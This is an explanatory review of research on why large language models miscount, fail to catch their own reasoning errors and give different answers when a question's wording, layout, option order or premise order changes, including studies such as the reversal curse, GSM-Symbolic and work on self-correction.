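# Why Large Language Models Miscount, Miss Their Own Errors and Change Answers When a Question Is Reworded

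## How a language model answers, and what counts as a failure

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of human writing, then train it further to answer questions, write code and follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and so do agents, which carry out longer jobs with little supervision. Many leading models are also vision-language models, which accept images as well as text and respond in text.

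Large language models make mistakes that few adults would make. They miscount the mugs in a picture, make an error in an argument and then reason from it as if it were correct, or answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when someone rewords it. These mistakes are surprising because the same models now solve mathematical problems that professionals had failed to solve for generations.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), leading AI systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but had trouble with spatial reasoning, with working out how many things a picture shows and with "recovering from basic errors in longer workflows". The report was written with guidance from over 100 experts and covers evidence up to December 2025. By then, AI systems had solved five of the six problems at the International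 Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, but most experts still agreed that AI could not solve mathematical problems that need "novel insight".

That last judgement was out of date before the year ended. By late November 2026, AI had helped to make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow. A formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture bearing on the distribution of prime numbers, had also been reported in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check a proof line by line. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google test of how often current models get simple questions right every time, cites both results on the same page as a picture of coffee mugs that models from several companies miscount.

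Researchers describe this profile of abilities as "jagged". Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, trace the word to a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who found that the tasks AI could take over from knowledge workers were not the ones people found easy. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar observation in 1988, when he pointed out that high-level reasoning takes little computation compared with basic perception.

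A model's jaggedness depends on what its scores are compared with, and Morris and colleagues propose comparing them with human scores. They take the model's score on each task, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation. The spread of the results is the model's jaggedness index. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above and 0.47 above, so the index fell from 1.50 to 0.91. The example only illustrates the method, since two tasks are far too few to characterise a model. Still, the visual puzzle score rose from below the human average to above it in one generation, so it is worth checking the date of any result about what models cannot do.

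### From a question to an answer

Before a model processes a question, software splits the text into tokens, which are often pieces of words. "Miscounting" might become "mis", "count" and "ing". The model receives a code number for each token instead of its letters.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of layers. For each token, the transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. Researchers have read a running count from them using probes, which are simple predictors trained for that purpose.

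Information moves between tokens through an operation called attention. For each token, attention assigns a weight to that token and to every earlier one. No weight is negative and together they add up to 1. The result is a weighted average:

output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here each v is a list of numbers computed from one token's residual stream, and each w is its weight. If three tokens have the values 10, 0 and 5 at the same position in their lists, and their weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the weighted sum at that position is 7.5. Training determines which tokens get the weight. In "the vase fell because it was top-heavy", a useful pattern would put much of the weight for "it" on "vase".

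After the last layer, the transformer turns the final token's list into a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Suppose the only candidates are "4", with probability 0.8, and "5", with probability 0.2. Halving the temperature squares both numbers and rescales them to add up to 1, so "4" rises to about 0.94. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token.

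Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. Computers round as they add, so the order of a long sum can change its last digits, and that order can depend on how many other users' requests share the chip. When two tokens are almost tied, this small difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the text. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) reports that when the company sent 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B, it got 80 different texts, which first diverged around the 103rd token. When the engineers kept the order of the sums constant, all 1,000 texts were identical.

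Each token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. The model can therefore work in steps, and the reasoning it writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, typically by rewarding those that end in a correct answer. This has produced large gains in mathematics and coding. But a wrong step also stays in the input, so the model computes every later token from text that includes the error.

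### Three ways to fail

A miscount is the simplest of the three failures to define. Someone asks how many items a text, list or picture contains, and the model gives the wrong number. In the picture of coffee mugs, the question is how many mugs at the front have no steam rising from them, and the answer is four.

An error goes unnoticed when a model makes a mistake in its argument and neither corrects nor flags it. Bengio and colleagues give an example, adapted from real responses, in which a user poses a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered that it was a sugar cube and defended this line by line. It conceded that sugar is white, but said that a cube looks dark once it is in the coffee, and concluded that everything fitted nicely. A model can also reach the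 right answer when some of its steps are wrong. A reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before correctly settling on the coffee bean, but just before choosing it, the model wrote that the pencil and the candle seem to fit well, for a reason that counts against them.

The phrase "recovering from basic errors in longer workflows" covers both faulty arguments and failures caused by something in the agent's surroundings. For example, a pop-up advertisement on a website can make an agent fail a whole task.

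The remaining failure is inconsistency under rewording, or giving different answers to questions that mean the same thing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who might write "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan". A customer-service agent that handles only one of these requests correctly is inconsistent, even if its overall success rate is high.

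Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, catalogue hundreds of studies of such behaviour. They count a response as a failure if it departs significantly from the expected logic, relevance or factual correctness, and they distinguish poor performance from performance that looks adequate but is unstable. They class miscounting as poor performance, a fundamental weakness that extends even to reasoning models, and sensitivity to wording as instability. They also note that models struggle to assess worked solutions to mathematical word problems, although assessing a solution is arguably easier than producing one. The catalogue is a useful survey of the field, but many of its studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, so its findings describe those models better than current ones.

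### Right once and right every time

Since sampling is random, whether a model "can" answer a question is usually a matter of how often. Call p the probability that it answers one particular question correctly on a single try. If the tries are independent, three measures follow:

- pass@1 = p, the chance of a correct answer on one try
- pass@4 = 1 − (1 − p)⁴, the chance of at least one correct answer in four tries
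- pass^4 = p⁴, the chance of four correct answers in four tries

| pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.8% | 6.3% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| 97% | more than 99.99% | 88.5% |
| 99% | more than 99.99% | 96.1% |

A model that is right 97% of the time fails every try in only about one in 1.2 million sets of four tries, so its pass@4 score is nearly perfect. It is right on all four just 88.5% of the time. Which number matters depends on the job. A programmer with a good automatic test can generate four versions of some code and keep whichever one works. A company whose chatbot issues refunds can't choose among attempts this way. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced the stricter measure, which requires every try to be right, for customer service.

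The arithmetic holds for one question at a time. A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions, reports an average over many, and an average of 97% does not imply a pass^4 of 88.5%. If a model always gets the same 97 questions out of 100 right and the other three wrong, its pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4 are all 97%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore calculates the measure for each task first and averages afterwards. Uneven difficulty can raise pass^4 above the figure calculated from the average, but cannot lower it below that figure. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses this inequality as a diagnostic, treating a large gap as a sign that the tries have something in common.

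A model can pass many more tasks at least once than it passes every time. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of tasks on a single try (pass@1). If it had the same 69% chance on every task, it would pass all four of four tries on 23% of tasks and at least one on 99%. It actually passed all four on 50% and at least one on 84%. Over eight tries, it passed 44% of tasks every time, failed 13% every time, and had mixed results on the other 43%. Two other models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, had the same pass@1 score of 29%, but over eight tries GLM-5.2 passed 16% of tasks every time, while Kimi K3 passed no task every time.

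Estimating pass^4 from a small number of runs also requires care. If a model succeeds in six out of eight runs, the formula in *τ-bench* gives 21%, because 15 of the 70 possible groups of four runs contain only successes. Simply raising the success rate to the fourth power, 0.75⁴, would give 32%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes researchers for too often publishing only pass@1 from a single run, which isn't enough data to estimate pass^4.

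### Consistent and wrong

A high pass^4 requires correct answers, but a model's answers can agree with one another and all be wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and science questions, took each model's most likely answer and then sampled 15 more. They recorded a "self-consistent error" when all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong. Across nine models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, errors that varied from sample to sample became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. The models were from 2024, and none was a reasoning model.

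Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more likely to agree. The study compared Qwen3 models of two sizes with and without a chain of thought on five benchmarks, and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model gives four wrong answers, three of them "12" and one "15", that chance is one half. Reasoning raised it in all ten comparisons, for instance from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. The models were also wrong less often with reasoning, and the average share of problems they got right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. These models are small by current standards, and whether the largest ones behave the same way is an open question.

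In medicine, more consistent models may even make more mistakes. Across 440 pairings of a model with a medical concept, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models which applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to mistakes than others with equal benchmark performance. This is a correlation across models, and other differences between them might explain it. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict where the model would make mistakes.

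### Telling a new run from a new wording

A model may change its answer to a reworded question because of the new wording, or because its answers vary even when the wording stays the same. Suppose it answers a question correctly 90% of the time with either of two wordings. Someone who asks each version once will get one right answer and one wrong one 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even though the wording makes no difference.

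Rabanser and colleagues separately measured how results varied across repeated runs and across rewordings, in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times with identical wording, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and then ran five paraphrases. They scored repeated runs of each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. The score is 0 for a model that succeeds half the time and 1 for a model that always succeeds or always fails. For rewording, they divided accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original instructions, capping the result at 1. Repeated runs often ended differently, even with recent models. Paraphrases hurt some models much more than others, though the latest models generally did somewhat better. Most models coped well when the researchers deliberately made their software tools fail.

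The rewording score compares averages, so it misses changes that cancel out. If new wording makes a model fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, the model still gets a perfect score, even though twenty outcomes changed. To detect these changes, a researcher has to ask every version several times and compare the answers question by question.

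## 2021 to 2024: answers that change when the question is reworded

### One fact, several wordings

Researchers made this kind of comparison before chatbots became common. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns covering 38 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born or which network first showed a television series. "*Homeland* premiered on" and "*Homeland* originally aired on" should both end in "Showtime". A model counts as consistent if it gives both sentences the same ending, even a wrong one.

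The models were versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which are transformers like today's chatbots but were trained to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence rather than to predict the next word. To make the task easier, Elazar and colleagues let the models choose only from answers of the right kind, such as a list of places for a birthplace. They compared every pair of patterns for the same fact, so a fact with eight patterns gave 28 comparisons. The most consistent model, BERT-large, gave matching answers in 61% of comparisons. It got 48% of the facts right with the standard pattern, but only 29.5% of them right with all of their patterns.

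BERT-large was more consistent on facts it got right at least once (65%) than on facts it never got right (48%), so part of the problem was missing knowledge, which more training text helps to supply. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) compared RoBERTa models trained on between one million and about 30 billion tokens, and found that accuracy and consistency both rose with every increase. But ordinary training never directly penalizes a model for treating two wordings differently. When Elazar and colleagues added a penalty for disagreement between paraphrases, BERT became more consistent even on kinds of fact that the extra training had not covered, though it was still far from perfectly consistent.

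### The reversal curse

A question can also reverse the order in which a fact was stated. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3, meaning that they trained it further, on a small set of texts. These stated facts about invented people, for example that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Each group had 30 facts, and each fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept the name and the description in the same order.

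GPT-3 gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time when the description had come before the name in training, but almost never when the name had come first. In the second case, the correct name was no more probable than the name of another invented person, so there was no weak association that a better prompt might have brought out. Larger models, more paraphrases and a different model family made no difference.

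To look for the same effect with facts about real people, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it could name a parent 79% of the time. When they gave it those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33%, even though they asked each question ten times and counted a single right answer as a success. For example, GPT-4 could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked who her son was.

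The celebrity result is weaker evidence than the result with invented composers. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4's training data contained, and its developers may have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals. However, Llama-1 models without such training showed a similar gap. The two questions are also not strict paraphrases, since each requires a different half of the same fact. People have some trouble with reversed recall too, and are slower to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards.

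A model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt, so the failure lies in what training stores, not in the logic. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training a model on "A is B" makes it more likely to predict B after A but does not reward it for predicting A after B.

Later experiments support this account, because changing the training changed the result. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names kept intact. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversal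 tasks than ordinary ones. Golovneva and colleagues also explain that a bigger training set is not enough, because most facts appear so rarely that many appear in only one order even across the whole internet.

### Colons, capitals and option A

A model's accuracy can change when only the layout of the prompt changes. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied whether a label was "Passage" or "PASSAGE", whether a colon or a dash followed it, and how much space separated the parts. They tried ten layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median gap between the highest and lowest accuracy on a task was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, over a larger set of layouts.

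Differences of this size can change which model looks better. If either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points with another layout.

Some of these changes may come from the scoring rather than the model. Many benchmarks use a simple program to find the answer in a response, and the program may mark a correct answer wrong if its form is unexpected. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared such programs with a second language model acting as judge, using 12 prompt templates. With the judge, accuracy was higher and varied little between templates. Carefully designed matching rules gave similarly steady results. On newer benchmarks, the ranking of the models also stayed much the same from template to template, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be an identical order. *Flaw or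 Artifact?* concludes that the sensitivity to wording reported in earlier studies came largely from their scoring methods.

Strict scoring explains only part of the differences in the 2023 models' scores. Sclar and colleagues found larger differences when they required an exact match at the start of the response, but their main figures come from another method, which checks whether the model gives the correct option a higher probability than the other valid options. The model doesn't have to write anything under this method, so it can't lose points for unusual phrasing. However, it might have expressed the right answer in words that are not among the options, which this method would miss. Average scores can also stay steady while individual answers change.

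Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these scoring problems, but models' scores still depended on the order of the options. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Llama-30B scored 53.1% with the options in their original order. Moving every correct answer to A raised its score to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. GPT-3.5's score varied less, from 60.9% when the correct answers were all D to 74.2% when they were all C.

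A model might favour the first option because it comes first or because it is labelled A. To separate these effects, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters in one test, so that the first option might be labelled C, and removed them in another. For each letter, they measured how often GPT-3.5 got a question right when that letter was the correct answer, and calculated the standard deviation across letters. It was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. So for GPT-3.5 the letters mattered much more than the positions. In some other models, including Llama-30B, a clear bias remained without the letters.

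Zheng and colleagues describe the bias as a product of two numbers:

probability of choosing a letter ∝ bias towards the letter × belief in the option's content

Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4 based on their content, but has a bias of 0.7 towards A and 0.3 towards D. If the correct option is D and the wrong one is A, multiplying content probability by bias gives 0.18 for D and 0.28 for A, so the model picks the wrong answer. If the two options swap places, the content probabilities stay the same, but the correct option now wins by 0.42 to 0.12. One possible repair is to estimate the bias by rotating the options on a small sample of questions, then divide it out of the model's probabilities on the rest. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order did not help, and asking it to think step by step helped little.

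Option order is still a concern. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (August 2026) reports that accuracy and sensitivity to order diverge, so a model's score on a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to how much that score would change if the options were reordered.

### The order of the premises

The order of an argument's premises should also make no difference to its conclusion. If A implies B, B implies C, and A is true, then C is true whichever statement comes first. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) generated logic puzzles from nonsense words, with rules such as "If fum, then wozz", and asked models for a complete proof. With 12 rules listed in the order in which the proof needs them, GPT-4-turbo gave a valid proof 96.5% of the time. With the same rules in other orders, its success rate fell to between 76% and 84.5%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's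 fell from 30% to 2% or less.

The models tended to apply the rules in the order listed. If the next rule needed a fact they had not yet proved, they often made the fact up. GPT-4-turbo did this in 1.5% of puzzles when the rules were in proof order, and in 10% to 12.5% when they were not.

Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences in 220 problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, loses ten bills on the way home, spends half of what remains, triples his money and changes it into 5-dollar bills. The answer is 240 bills. The reordered version mentions the loss last but still places it on the way home. One model subtracted the ten bills at the end and answered 290.

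A hurried person might do the same. These reorderings were also not a random sample. To help with the rewriting, Chen and colleagues used a program that tried different orders until a model failed, and they kept that order if the correct answer stayed the same. The nine-point drop for GPT-4-turbo is therefore closer to what an unlucky user would see than to what an average user would. The logic puzzles don't have this problem, because the researchers fixed the orders in advance.

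### What next-word training predicts

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation for many of these results. They advise starting from the task of autoregression, or next-word prediction. A model shaped by next-word prediction should do better when the task it is given is common, the question is in a common form and the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood has nothing to do with being right.

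Decoding a cipher is such a task. In the simplest kind, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the rule is the same whether the hidden message is ordinary or bizarre. GPT-4 decoded messages correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, and 13% of the time when it was unlikely.

Probability theory shows how this can happen:

P(answer given question) ∝ P(answer) × P(question given answer)

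In a cipher, the second factor should determine the answer, because only one message fits the code. But suppose the model decodes imprecisely, so that the true message fits only 100 times better than a similar, more familiar one. If the familiar message is 1,000 times more common in ordinary text, it comes out ten times more likely overall, and the model writes a fluent but wrong sentence.

This predicts that errors will tend towards familiar text, so a model should recall a fact best in the direction people usually state it. Writers mention Tom Cruise and then his mother much more often than the reverse, and GPT-4 did better in that direction. People also tend to state premises in the order the argument uses them, which fits the results on premise order.

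Word frequency in the training text explains less about the effects of layout and option letters. If common formats were easier, the same formats should be easy for most models trained on similar text. Sclar and colleagues found only weak agreement between models on which formats were easy. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent preference for particular letters, even among Llama models of different sizes trained on the same data. Word frequency therefore can't be the whole cause. Song and colleagues list two other causes of such biases. One is the design of the transformer, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. The other is training on the judgements of human raters, who have biases of their own.

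### School problems with new numbers

A model might do better on a familiar wording not only because of next-word training but also because the test questions leaked into its training data. Benchmarks such as GSM8K are public, and a model that has seen a question with its answer can get it right without working it out.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, set out to check this for school mathematics. The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times. The 5,000 new problems needed the same steps as the originals. In a separate test they added a clause that sounded relevant but changed nothing. These are some of their results, as percentages of correct answers:

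| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of "genuine logical reasoning". They also wrote that every model did worse on the new problems, but their figures show Llama3-8b-instruct and o1-mini doing slightly better and GPT-4o unchanged. Changing only the names made little difference to the average scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more.

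Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) raised the first serious objection, a statistical one, in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. They pointed out that the original score is itself an estimate, based on only 100 problems. If a model gets 85 of them right, the standard error of that score is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 3.6 percentage points. Phi-3-mini's drop of 4.3 points could easily be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the original score as exact, which makes small drops look more certain than they are.

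They replied that chance should play little part in the results, because someone who understands a simple problem will solve every version of it and someone who doesn't will solve none. Gemma2-9b didn't behave this way, as it sometimes solved a problem but failed the same problem with new names. They conceded, though, that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. Their argument is a fair description of an ideal reasoner, but it can't establish that a drop in the average is real, because that requires accounting for sampling error.

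Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models, all with downloadable weights. Using a statistical model that allows some problems to be harder than others, they found a significant change in only eight. The new problems also contain larger numbers than the originals, which explained the change in half of those eight. Even a small increase in errors per calculation can lower the final score, because a solution with several calculations has several chances to go wrong. Arithmetic errors can therefore matter even though 98.3% of Gemma2-9b-it's written calculations on the new problems were correct, a figure Mirzadeh and colleagues had used to argue that arithmetic was not the trouble.

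Neither objection applies to the last column of the table, where the drops are far too large to be chance. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average, but they still count towards the total of 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted them and answered 185. This error is to be expected on the next-word account, since nearly every number in a school problem is needed to solve it.

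In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* retested GPT-4o and also tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. Accuracy on these dropped almost exactly as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then removed the problems whose added clause a sensible reader might think relevant, such as a remark that the goods had been on sale for a different price the month before. On the 117 of 945 problems that remained, the drop was between zero and two points, too small to distinguish from chance. With a more lenient filter, which kept 36% of the problems, the drops were also indistinguishable from zero.

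Both studies tested the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024, so better training can't explain its recovery, and a good part of the original drop probably came from the questions. A pupil who reads that five kiwis were undersized may well wonder whether the teacher wants them left out. Ambiguous wording doesn't explain some of the other 2024 errors. One problem gives the current prices of school supplies, mentions that they were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. The model o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291. Irrelevant clauses did mislead the models of 2024 some of the time, but the headline 65-point drop is not a reliable measure of how badly models reason. For the two Claude models, the effect, if there is one, is a few points at most.

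### Alice's brother

In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) tested the leading models of the time on four versions of a puzzle, each with different numbers of siblings. One example is: "If Alice has four brothers and one sister, how many sisters does her brother have?" The answer is two, because Alice is also his sister. Most models rarely got the puzzle right, and many never did.

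The best models' results depended heavily on the numbers in the puzzle. In a later version of the study, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) report average success rates of 59% for GPT-4o, 51% for Claude 3 Opus and 48% for GPT-4. GPT-4's success rate was close to zero on one version of the puzzle and close to 100% on another. They ran each version 60 times, so the standard error of each rate is at most about 6.5 percentage points, too small for random variation between runs to explain the gap. This is better evidence than GSM-Symbolic offers that a trivial change can make a strong model fail, though it comes from a handful of closely related puzzles.

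The models could do the separate parts of the task. They mostly answered correctly, whatever the numbers were, when asked how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. The second question has the same answer as the original one. But the models did not reliably count Alice among her brother's sisters.

The puzzle became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out the next month and solved all four versions almost every time, but did poorly on an unpublished variant that included both Alice and a brother called Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original puzzle had leaked into its training data. To see whether a leak could have this effect, they fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original. It had solved almost none of the versions before, and now scored nearly perfectly on most of them, but it still failed on the variant with Bob.

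This shows that leaked questions can produce such a pattern, but not that they did so in Claude's case. A month is very little time for a new puzzle to get into a finished model, and the variant may simply have been harder. Leaks can explain a high score on the published wording, but not why the model fails when the wording changes. They also can't explain the results for the invented composers in the reversal experiment, because those facts existed nowhere else.

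Reasoning models did much better on the puzzles, with some exceptions. Nezhurina and colleagues gave them newer variants, which were less likely to have leaked into the training data. On one variant, about male and female friends instead of brothers and sisters, DeepSeek-R1 was right 59% of the time and o1-mini 53%, and their accuracy still varied widely when the numbers in the puzzle changed. R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, was right 0.3% of the time, despite scoring 94.3% on a benchmark of much harder mathematics. Across three of the newer puzzles, the largest models without reasoning training stayed below 20%, while o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% and varied only slightly. The training data of those two models are secret, so they may have included the puzzles.

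All of these reasoning models date from 2024 or early 2025, so by the following year the breakdown seen in 2024 no longer described the best systems. Researchers have since run controlled rewording tests on 2026 models, and others have looked for the same instability in answers to medical and legal questions.

In the sibling study, the most frequent answer to versions with low success rates was wrong, so asking many times and taking the majority answer would not have helped. When Nezhurina and colleagues pointed out mistakes to the 2024 models and asked them to think again, the models often wrote a longer explanation and reached the same wrong number.

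## 2022 to 2024: can a model correct its own reasoning?

Self-correction means a model reviews and revises its own answer without outside information about whether the answer is right. People often catch mistakes by rereading their work, and in 2022 and early 2023 several results suggested that language models could do the same. By mid-2024, researchers had traced many of the reported gains to outside help or to poor first prompts. Most of these experiments used GPT-4 or older models, which were not reasoning models.

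### Estimating whether an answer is right

To correct a wrong answer, a model first has to recognise that the answer is wrong. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested this ability in Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The models answered questions on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, programming and story completion. Each model then received a question again with one of its own answers and had to label that answer "True" or "False". The probability it gave to "True" is called P(True).

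Such an estimate is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, about 70% of the answers with a P(True) of 70% should be correct. With 20 examples in the prompt, the largest model's estimates were reasonably well calibrated, and the answers it rated above 50% were correct far more often than its answers overall. This gap grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that checking was improving faster than answering, which fits the common intuition that checking is easier than solving.

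Without examples in the prompt, the estimates were poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. The models also tended to overestimate how plausible their own answers were. Showing a model five of its answers to the same question before it judged one of them helped, but less so in mathematics and programming, where it had a long solution to check. These tests did not require any model to revise its answers.

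### Gains from self-feedback

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model wrote a draft, gave feedback on it, and used the feedback to write a new version, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks and three models, including GPT-4, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. Judges preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies to its original ones 74.6% of the time. In a task that required a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, GPT-4's score rose from 15% to 45%.

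Mathematics was the exception. On school problems, GPT-4's score rose from 92.9% to 93.1% and ChatGPT's from 74.8% to 75.0%, while GPT-3.5's did not improve. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its solutions, although about a quarter were wrong. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, scores rose by more than five points.

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model wrote a note about what had gone wrong after a failed attempt, saved it in memory and read it before trying again. Accuracy rose by 20 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, it rose from 80% to 91%.

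On HotpotQA, however, a program compared each answer with the correct one, and the model retried only the questions it had got wrong, so it could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The notes seem to have helped, since the model solved none of the failed questions when it retried them without notes. But a user asking a real question has no correct answer for the program to check against.

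For programming, the model wrote its own tests and a computer ran them. This is fairer, but it depends on the quality of the tests. On MBPP, another set of programming tasks, accuracy fell from 80% to 77%, and 16.3% of the solutions that passed the model's tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues also tried removing parts of the method on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with both tests and notes. With tests alone it stayed at 60%, and with notes alone it fell to 52%, because it kept editing programs that already worked. The drop from 60% to 52% is only four problems, but larger experiments soon gave the same result.

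### Review without the correct answers

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated some of the successful experiments with and without the correct answers. In the assisted version, the review stopped as soon as the answer was right. In the unaided version, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with up to two rounds of review. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

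| Model | Test | First answer | Review stops when answer is right | Unaided review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The assisted gains are less impressive than they look, at least on multiple-choice questions, because random guessing could produce similar ones. Suppose a program tells GPT-3.5 that its answer is wrong, and the model then picks at random among the options it has not tried. CommonSenseQA offers five options, so the model would find the right one within two more tries half the time, raising its score from 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 scored 89.7%. Guessing the same way would have raised GPT-4's score to 91%, but it reached only 85.5%.

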